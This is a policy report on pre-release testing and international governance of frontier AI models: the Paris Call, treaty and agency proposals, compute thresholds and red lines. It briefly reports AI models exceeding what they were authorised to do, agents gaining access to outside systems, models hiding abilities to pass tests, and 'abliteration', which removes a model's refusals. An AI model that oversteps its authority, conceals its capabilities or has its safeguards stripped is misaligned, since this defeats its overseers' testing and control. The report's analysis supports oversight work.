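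The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". In a comment on the institute's summary page, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further and said that companies were planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. The weakened pledges show that companies want the freedom to proceed, but they do not prove that any company has decided to release a demonstrably unsafe system.

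Some changes strengthened the commitments, and a company can weaken its promise to stop while also looking for more kinds of danger. The same panel credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework that includes commitments to third-party audits, and noted that Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all these offers depended on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that others could verify. The companies did not specify what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide. One company's promise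 about its own conduct had become an offer that only governments or a large group of rivals could take up.

### Restraint without a legal duty

Companies have also accepted limits that no law required. By May 2026, five large American developers had signed agreements to let the government test their models, up from the two that Wang and colleagues credited at the end of 2024. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April. In the summer, OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than Anthropic's because it came soon after the order against Anthropic.

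In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. No law required OpenAI to stop, and delaying a flagship model costs a company money and gives its rivals time. The decision suggests that voluntary safety work can change a release.

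OpenAI's own tests found the problem with Astra, and OpenAI would also decide when the model was fit for release. The company had other reasons for caution by then, including public anger over incidents in which its agents had gained access to outside systems, so it is unclear from this case how much its safety commitments contributed to that caution. It is also unclear how often companies find a comparable fault and release the model anyway, because outsiders rarely hear about those decisions.

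## Proposals for internationally coordinated testing

OpenAI alone tested Astra, judged the results and decided what followed. Proposals for coordinated testing would give at least one of those jobs to someone outside the company. Some would give it to national governments that agree to use similar methods. Others would give it to an American body whose rules foreign companies would have to follow to serve American customers. The most ambitious would create an international institution with the power to certify a country's laws or pause a company's work.

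### Declarations that leave power with governments

The office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026 with twenty-two signatories. They represented twenty states and the European Commission, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The statement was left open for other leaders to endorse.

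The leaders call on companies to develop "transparent safety protocols" that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Evaluators should be qualified and have "sufficient access to assess risks". Although the leaders call for "mandatory" testing, they address this request to companies and do not ask any parliament to pass a law. They separately ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. A company could therefore claim to have met the leaders' request by making testing compulsory under its own internal rules, which is probably a weaker result than Finland and Norway had in mind.

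The leaders go further when they ask members of the United Nations to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". If a company in California trained a model that could break into most corporate networks, the institution could call governments to a meeting, but this wording gives it no power to delay the release or see the model. Someone would also have to tell the institution about the test result, and the leaders do not name the thresholds or say who must report when one is crossed.

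The signatories also address countries that cannot test frontier models themselves, saying that governments should ensure all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". This matters to signatories such as Kenya and Moldova, whose citizens will use the models but whose governments have little chance of getting a model from its developer before launch.

President Macron had been working with a smaller group. According to ChannelNews' *Pause IA salue la prise de conscience par le G7 des risques* (2026), which cites Politico, he announced after the June G7 summit that G7 members would build a platform for a few democracies to agree on common standards. Those contacts led to the Paris Call of 9 November. Unlike the September leaders, Macron also got companies to sign.

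### The testing clauses of the Paris Call

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), reproduced by the Government of the Netherlands, commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. They give priority to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control over a model. They expect existing groups such as the International Network to help make results comparable. They also agree to publish "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results.

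The developers' own promise on testing is weaker. They will "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models can therefore carry on as before, and one that doesn't can argue that testing would be inappropriate. The clause doesn't require evaluation before release.

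Elsewhere the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This covers the whole life of a model and includes evaluation by third parties, but its force depends on each country's standards. If a government required a test before release, the promise would oblige a signatory to submit to it, but the law would already do so. Where a government has set no standard, signatories have nothing to comply with. The text also does not specify which country's authorities count when a company trains a model in one country and sells it in another.

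The Call's provisions on shutdown cover more of the period before release than its other provisions do. Developers commit to mechanisms that can halt a model "including during training and internal use", stages that a test timed to the public launch would miss. The commitment covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but set no rule for testing against it.

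### Who signed in Paris

Published counts of the companies range from seven to ten. ABC Color reports that executives from seven companies took part in the meeting. The Dutch government lists nine signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian prime minister's office adds Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, making ten, as Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same ten names. Ten is the best-supported figure, and the Dutch list may omit a late addition. Four civil-society organisations also signed, including LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research group.

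The sources also disagree about which governments endorsed the declaration. The Canadian list has the six already named, and the Dutch page adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Those nine states are exactly France and the eight countries whose leaders joined Macron's meeting, so Dutch officials may have copied a list of participants. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Downing Street confirmed Prime Minister Andy Burnham's participation, whereas Finland's president confirmed his country's support for the declaration. This is consistent with Britain having attended without signing. Japan's position is less clear, because Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts it among the first endorsers. Six remains the more likely number, although the official Dutch page lists nine.

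All of those six governments except France had already endorsed the September call. Macron's main achievement was therefore to bring in companies, including two of the three leading American developers. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign.

Even the leaders who took part wanted different things. Libnanews reports that Burnham offered the UK institute's expertise and said he would make AI a top priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, supported more technical exchange but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Under her approach, governments could share test methods while disagreeing about whether tests should be compulsory.

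The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that the signatories had agreed no shared limits on risk. This gap is serious because two countries could publish the same result in the same format, such as a model succeeding in 30% of its attacks on a mock network, and one could delay the model while the other approved it. The Élysée's communiqué also gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

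The Call's organisers do not appear to have answered CeSIA publicly. Their best defence would be that comparable results are useful even without penalties, since a shared format would at least let one institute see how another reached its result. That defence works only if the signatories publish something, and the Call sets no date for them to start.

### American bodies with reach abroad

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under federal supervision. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to participate in order to sell models in the United States.

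This is a national design, but its second stage would also affect foreign developers. A company in Paris or Seoul that wanted American customers would have to meet rules that its own government had no vote on. A developer that sold only at home could ignore them. A developer that published its weights abroad and let Americans download them could also ignore the rules, unless the United States restricted use of the weights too.

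An industry body can often hire specialists and revise technical rules faster than a legislature can, but its members may write lenient rules for themselves. FINRA deals with part of this problem because the government supervises it and most brokers who serve the public must belong to it. A company that disliked a result could leave Hassabis's body during its voluntary stage. The body appears to remain a proposal. The White House Accord, which Google signed, relies on each company to hire its own auditors, and the Paris Call's signatories refer to national authorities and existing networks but do not mention such a body.

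Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves the design of an airliner before airlines may fly it and can ground an aircraft type after an accident. An AI agency with the same powers could test a model before release, refuse approval, and order its withdrawal if a fault appeared later. Like Hassabis's body, it would be American but would affect foreign companies that wanted to sell in the United States. Amodei's separate proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could start before an agency exists.

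According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei set out in a later essay five elements that he considers a minimum for legislation. Amodei also opposed broad pre-emption, meaning a federal law that would override state laws. Without broad pre-emption, an audit law such as Illinois' could stay in force alongside federal rules, so a developer might face several American regimes in addition to any foreign ones.

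The aviation model fits Amodei's belief that good choices by developers and governments can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz, a prominent AI commentator, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for future ones. Their disagreement affects how much a certificate would show about a model's safety. Aviation regulators test for failures that engineers largely understand, but if an AI model can do things its testers have not thought of, it could pass every test and still be dangerous.

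Either body would need a law from Congress before it could compel anyone. Prospects for such a law improved in November, when Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections. Some lawmakers were discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. But President Trump still opposes broad restrictions and can veto a bill.

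OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum in June, and the company wants the United States to lead the work on common standards. American leadership would be practical because most of the leading developers are in the United States and CAISI already has agreements with five of them. After the June order against Anthropic, however, foreign governments in the forum would want some assurance that the United States could not cut off their access to a model.

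### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 22 November that companies should agree on thresholds and not cross them until researchers could better understand and monitor their models. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea eight days later. They wrote that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold should depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

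OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the *N* pieces that actually follow the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, up to *p*_*N*, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_*N*)^(−1/*N*).

For three pieces with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. Developers can measure perplexity while a model is still in training, well before anyone could run a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

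The measure has drawbacks for an agreement between rivals. Two companies' figures are comparable only if they use the same text and divide it the same way. A company could also make its model look worse than it is to stay below the limit. Perplexity, even when low, does not measure whether a model can attack a power grid. OpenAI therefore wants to use it alongside other evaluations. According to The Straits Times, Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

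Altman and Brockman base their case for common limits on competition. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and A News reports that the company cited the burden of that pause as a reason for standards that would let developers be careful without falling behind. This directly addresses Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause. But OpenAI's proposal works only if rivals join and someone checks their figures. Companies may also need government permission, since competition law generally discourages competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

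### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, who researches international AI governance at Oxford, and his co-authors proposed that states create an International AI Organization. It would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other areas with their own laws, rather than companies or models. National regulators would license and supervise developers, and the organisation would check whether each country's rules met an international minimum.

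Suppose country A has a licensing law and inspectors who enforce it, while country B has neither. The organisation certifies A and refuses B. A company in B could still train and sell a powerful model, but certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from B. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to B. B's government would then have a commercial reason to pass a licensing law, even if it cares little about the risk.

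Trager and his co-authors based their proposal partly on aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments' supervision of airlines and leaves the inspection of aircraft to the governments themselves. An international body would similarly certify countries based on how well they regulate AI, so developers wouldn't have to give an unreleased model to international staff who might leak it. However, a government with good laws could still enforce them leniently against a favoured company. The proposed ban on importing goods made with AI from uncertified countries would also be difficult to apply, because a customs officer can't tell by looking at a car part whether its designer used such a model.

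One proposal covers only civilian AI, so a military model could be exempt from its tests even if the same company had built a civilian version.

### A treaty with power to pause

Under certification, the national regulator would decide how to respond to a bad test result. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give that decision to an international network of AI safety institutes. Developers above a threshold based on computing power would face audits of their models, information security and governance. The network would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

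The treaty would let companies continue unless the institutes found a problem, which should make it easier for governments to accept than a general ban. It would also take effect early, since a developer knows before training begins roughly how much computing power it will use. A pause during development could prevent an accident inside the company, which a delayed release could not.

Before the institutes could do this work, the treaty's parties would have to give them legal powers at home, which the present International Network does not provide, and decide how to settle disagreements. If the British institute judged a model too dangerous and the American one did not, requiring unanimity to block a release would let the developer's home country protect the developer. Majority voting would let foreign officials halt an American company's most valuable project, which the United States would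 be unlikely to accept.

The treaty's audits would also cover risks that a model test alone would miss. A model might pass a test because its safeguards worked well, but anyone who stole its weights could remove those safeguards. An audit of information security would check whether the weights could be stolen.

### An agency on the nuclear model

Altman and many others have pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check states' accounts of their nuclear material, as a model for governing AI. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes one version. National governments would regulate developers according to how much computing power they used, through risk assessments, advance approvals, reports on data centre use and conditions for release. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems.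 Governments would support it with a Secure Chips Agreement, based on existing export controls, to limit the spread of advanced chips.

In this design the agency would mainly oversee national regulators, as Trager's organisation would, and national law would still determine the response to a bad result. Belfield also proposes tracking hardware. Large training runs need many advanced chips in data centres that use a lot of power, so inspectors could look for these data centres without examining a model.

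An essay from *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika republished in Russian, gives reasons to doubt the nuclear comparison. Inspectors can account for nuclear material far more easily than for the components of AI. States built and tightly control nuclear weapons, but private companies with strong commercial incentives build most AI and move faster than governments can regulate them. AI is also spreading through almost every part of the economy. The essay adds that people who cite the nuclear system tend to exaggerate its success, and that AI has had no event comparable to the use of nuclear weapons in 1945 to turn fear into political action.

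The objection about tracking is weaker against Belfield's plan than against a general appeal to the IAEA, because chips and data centres are fairly easy to count. The objection is stronger again once training ends, because a thief or an employee can copy the finished model file, and counting chips will not show where the copies went.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states, legal powers of verification and deep knowledge of the chemistry that AI evaluators worry about. But Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that it cannot compel an AI company to submit its evaluations for review or to consult it before releasing a model. A new agency with excellent scientists could have the same problem unless its founding treaty required governments to make their companies cooperate.

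Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) concluded that it was too soon to tell which broad type of regime was most feasible: one that limits who can have the technology, one that lets states develop it subject to verification, or an international monopoly. They thought several policies would be worthwhile under all three. Better testing is arguably one of them, since all three would require a way to identify dangerous models.

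### With or without the great powers

The treaty and the agency would both be much weaker without the United States and China. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both. Whether this is right depends on how much each government expects to gain by racing while the other holds back. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing while its rival holds back at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. It should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above two-thirds. If it valued racing alone at 5 instead, it would do better to race whatever its rival did.

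Reliable tests and audits could increase a government's confidence in its rival, though they would do little to change what it thinks it would gain by winning the AI race. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independent auditors can check. This would cover work done before a release as well as the release itself.

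Other experts would start without the two powers. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a proposed authority independent of both, possibly led by Canada. At a meeting about the proposal, Bengio said that countries like Canada could lose a lot if others used advanced AI unsafely or to dominate them economically. Such a coalition could agree more quickly than the United Nations, but its members produce few of the leading models, so it would have to rely on American companies' goodwill or their interest in its members' markets. Canada could also have a conflict of interest, because its government has announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a developer whose models the authority might have to test.

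### What each proposal specifies

The texts governments have signed are the vaguest about what happens after a bad test result. The designs proposed by researchers are more specific, but no government has to defend them to its voters or AI companies. Some entries below for the two American bodies assume powers like those of the regulators that Hassabis and Amodei used as models.

| | Threshold | Evaluators | Access | Consequence of a bad result | Enforcement |
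|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Call for Control** | Capability thresholds for convening states, with no levels given | Qualified and independent | "Sufficient" to assess risks | States may meet | None |
| **Paris Call** | "Frontier models", undefined | Qualified and independent | Not specified | Developers must be able to shut a model down, but no result obliges them to | Left to national authorities |
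| **Hassabis's standards body** | For the body to set, as FINRA sets its own rules | The standards body | For the body to set | Eventually, loss of the US market | Voluntary at first, then a condition of sale |
| **Amodei's federal agency** | For the agency to set, as in aviation | The agency | For the agency to set | Refusal of approval or withdrawal | US federal law |
| **OpenAI's common limits** | Perplexity and other measures, with no level given | None named in press reports | None described in press reports | No more powerful systems until safeguards improve | Agreement among developers |
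| **Certification of jurisdictions** | International minimum standards | National regulators, whose work the organisation examines | Set by national law | National penalties for the developer; a lax country loses its certificate | Import bans and export controls |
| **Conditional treaty** | Computing power | A network of safety institutes | Audits of models, security and governance | A pause in development | Treaty obligations |
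| **Belfield's international agency** | Computing power | National regulators, with international monitoring | Risk assessments and data-centre reports | Refusal of approval under national law | National law and an agreement on chips |

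## Thresholds that decide which models are tested

The conditional treaty and Belfield's agency would both select models by computing power, which a developer can estimate before training begins. But computing power does not show what the finished model can do, so a testing regime needs two thresholds. The trigger threshold determines which models must be tested, and the action threshold is the test result that requires a response, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

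Suppose a regulator tests every model above a certain size and delays any that breaks into a mock network in more than 20% of attempts. Without the size rule, the regulator would have to test thousands of harmless models or trust developers to volunteer the dangerous ones. If there were no 20% rule, officials and the developer would be arguing over what a score of 30% meant after the launch date had been announced. A testing trigger such as the size rule can be fairly crude because a mistake only leads to an unnecessary test, but an error in an action threshold such as the 20% rule could delay a safe product or let a dangerous one through.

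Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer cannot avoid the "systemic risk" classification by promising safeguards such as good filters, but it can count them later as part of reducing the risk.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold was unchanged in July 2026, according to the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 51*. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10^26. Both states use it to decide which developers have duties such as safety reporting. Neither requires a government test before release,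 but a testing law could use the same threshold.

For an ordinary large language model, the Commission accepts the estimate

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and another four to work out how the parameters should change.

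| Hypothetical model | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 billion parameters** | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| **100 billion parameters** | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| **500 billion parameters** | 35 trillion | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| **1 trillion parameters, 30 billion active per token** | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | No | No |

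The first two models are the same size, and a developer could keep a model of that size below the EU line by stopping training at 16.6 trillion tokens. The last model is a mixture of experts, a common design that uses only a small part of the network for each token, so *P* in the formula is 30 billion. It has ten times as many parameters as the first model but needs less than a third of the compute.

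The Commission also lets developers calculate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed used. With the Commission's example figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, 989 trillion operations a second at 50% use, 10,000 chips would pass 10^25 operations in about 23 days. An inspector could compare a developer's figure with electricity bills and data-centre records, which would make a false report harder to sustain.

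Either estimate may be off by 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that actually used 1.17 × 10^25. A state that wanted to catch every model above 10^25 would have to set its reporting threshold somewhat lower.

The counting rules matter as much as the formula, because two states that agreed on 10^25 but counted different activities would in effect have different thresholds. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It need not count compute used to generate publicly accessible data, test the model, or run experiments purely for research. Each exclusion is sensible on its own. The one for public data, for example, recognizes that nobody could trace the origin of every page on the internet.

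### The weakening link between compute and capability

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", and changes in how developers build models have made it less reliable. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning during post-training, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

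Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), explained how this changed the old ranking of models. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New post-training techniques then let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches an older one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough figure and varies by benchmark.

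OpenAI applied these techniques to a smaller model, GPT-5. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding. A law with a compute threshold between the two would have required testing for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the older pattern would have put GPT-5's pre-training at about 10^27 operations, so a threshold based on that pattern would have been far too high.

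This evidence does not show that GPT-5 fell below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI also counted only the final training run, and thought OpenAI had probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, including experiments. It expected GPT-6 to need more compute than either model, because developers could not keep expanding low-compute post-training for much more than a year. If that forecast is right, compute may again become a better guide to which models are strongest.

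Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, creates a bigger gap. Suppose a "teacher" with a trillion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It then generates a trillion tokens of private training data, at about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^24 operations. A "student" with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, including that data, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The Commission's rules count the operations used to generate the data but not those used to train the teacher, so the student's total is 3.8 × 10^24. That is well below the EU threshold, although the student may have gained considerable ability from a teacher whose training compute was twelve times the threshold. The Commission defines a "model" broadly, so a company that distils its own model might still have to treat the two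 as one. A competitor that distilled it would have a stronger case that the student was a new model.

Users can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by paying for repeated attempts, neither of which changes its training compute.

A compute threshold also misses small models that later acquire abilities once confined to large ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models able to run on a personal computer reach frontier capabilities in less than a year. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. But the usual test is whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and that standard rises as the frontier advances. A small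 model might be able to help someone build a weapon and still be too far behind the most advanced models to qualify on capability. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for what regulators do not know.

Compute remains useful as an early warning because no other measure is available before the model exists. A compute threshold works best alongside a power to add models that should be tested but fall below it.

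### Triggers based on capability or revenue

A regulator could instead require a full test once a model reached a certain score in, say, finding software flaws. This would cover the small student model and exempt a large one that performed poorly on every dangerous task. But someone would have to test each model to find out whether it needed the full test. A short screening test would mostly solve this problem, with the full test required only for models that score highly.

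Developers would usually run the screening, and they could keep a model below the threshold by making little effort to draw out its abilities. An honest developer with a weak testing team might get the same low score. A rule setting the minimum effort and computing budget for the screening would help, though officials would need to update it as techniques improved.

European law already has a capability trigger, since a model with "high impact capabilities" belongs in the systemic-risk class whatever its compute, but the Commission has not yet specified the benchmarks. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, the Commission gave priority to reviewing the compute threshold and set aside work on systemic-risk criteria. In practice, the threshold of 10^25 floating-point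 operations still determines how most models are classified. A developer whose model is above it may use benchmark results to argue that the model is exceptionally weak, but the developer bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

Revenue is easier to check because accountants can verify it. California reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The total includes affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid these duties by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. The rule also spares small firms the cost of compliance.

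Revenue measures a company's size, but a new laboratory with several billion dollars from investors may have hardly any revenue, and a state-funded institute may have none. A revenue threshold also takes effect late for a fast-growing company, because it uses the previous year's figure. For pre-release testing, revenue is better suited to deciding who pays for the test or gets help with it than to deciding which models are dangerous.

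### The secret benchmark

The trigger in Executive Order 14409 is also a capability measure. The NSA's director uses a classified cyber test to label a model "covered", and developers cannot look up that test. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that developers cannot decline the label, even though they can decline to hand over a model. "The NSA makes that call through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest," he wrote, in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). He is right that the order makes only the later steps voluntary. But the NSA would normally need a company's help to run the benchmark on an unreleased model kept on the company's own servers. The label is harder to avoid once a model is on sale or available for download, but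 by then it is too late to test the model before release.

If the test questions and threshold are secret, a developer cannot train a model to do badly on those questions or aim for a score just under the threshold. But secrecy also makes planning difficult. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to assess their own models' cyber abilities and arrange security clearances for staff before they know what the standard is. It also warns that companies that do not take part could find it harder to win government contracts. The Congressional Research Service noted a further risk to coverage if officials draw the criteria too narrowly.

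The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres that already hold clearances, so that outsiders could check the work without the questions being published. American officials could let other countries adopt the same threshold by publishing the level of ability that triggers a test and keeping only the individual tasks secret.

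### Developers' own danger levels

Companies have written their own action thresholds, and they often use the same words to mean different things. OpenAI's levels are "High" and "Critical". Anthropic calls one of its chemical and biological thresholds "CB-2". The definitions below come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

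| | Cyber | Chemical and biological |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: High** | Removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat |
| **OpenAI: Critical** | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known or new biological threat without human help |
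| **Anthropic: CB-2** | Not applicable | Covers novel chemical and biological weapons |

CB-2 looks closest to OpenAI's "Critical" level in biology because both cover new weapons. But a model that could make a known pathogen by itself, using connected laboratory equipment, would reach Critical and might not reach CB-2, because the pathogen would not be new. OpenAI defines "High" by comparing the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival that used today's internet as its baseline could test an identical model and report less added danger. There may be no cyber thresholds to compare. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 noted that the company's policy set no formal cyber threshold.

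Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but it also found that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A regulator would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the CB-2 result that the model posed no biological danger.

The labels also rest on different amounts of evidence. OpenAI applied its High cybersecurity label to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as a precaution, according to the model's system card. Another company might wait for proof of dangerous capability before applying an equivalent label. An international action threshold would therefore need both a definition and a rule for uncertain cases. Presuming danger until tests rule it out would cover many more models than requiring proof.

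Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Critical rating does not necessarily keep a model off the market. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later, it began a limited rollout with the model's strongest cyber functions restricted.

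Governments could replace these labels with a shared description of the harmful task, the attacker's skill and resources, the help the attacker would have without the model, and the success rate that meets the threshold. Developers could keep their own levels and also report against the shared description.

### Proposals for common red lines

A red line is an action threshold that is meant never to be crossed, whatever the benefits. Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed several in a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing in March 2024. They proposed that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek undue power, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses. They also proposed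 a red line against systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines. This protects the tests, because a model that can hide an ability can pass them.

Two months later, in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, governments committed to working on shared thresholds for severe risks, with the Paris summit of February 2025 as the next step. The summit's declaration contained no such thresholds. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which CeSIA helped organise. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The two texts closest to that request are the leaders' call of September 2026 and the Paris Call, and neither sets a red line.

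Pre-release tests could not cover some of the suggested red lines. The organisers of the Global Call gave mass surveillance as an example, but that depends on what a government does with a system. Evaluators can measure before release whether a model is able to attack a power grid unaided. Even then, diplomats would have to turn a phrase like "serious losses" into a task and a score, and a government that accepted the phrase might dispute the score once its own leading company was close to it.

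### When the test must take place

A compute threshold can alert regulators to a model before it is finished. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main pre-training run, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. If the run lasts three months, officials could hear of the model well before it ends and use the time to book evaluators. They could not yet measure the final model's abilities, but they could ask for tests of intermediate versions, which might reveal a dangerous ability early enough to change the rest of the training.

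A test before internal use would cover the months when staff give a new model access to company code and computers. This is the most important time to test a model that might act against its developer's wishes or escape its limits, but also the most disruptive, because developers try out many versions that never become products. A regime could limit the burden by requiring a short test before staff give a model broad access and a full evaluation later. California takes a lighter approach and has large developers send the state periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

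EU law already covers some models that companies use only internally. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, using a model for internal processes counts as placing it on the market if those processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights in the Union. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the AI Act exempts a model kept in-house. The Act probably doesn't cover a model used purely for research, even if that research is building the next model.

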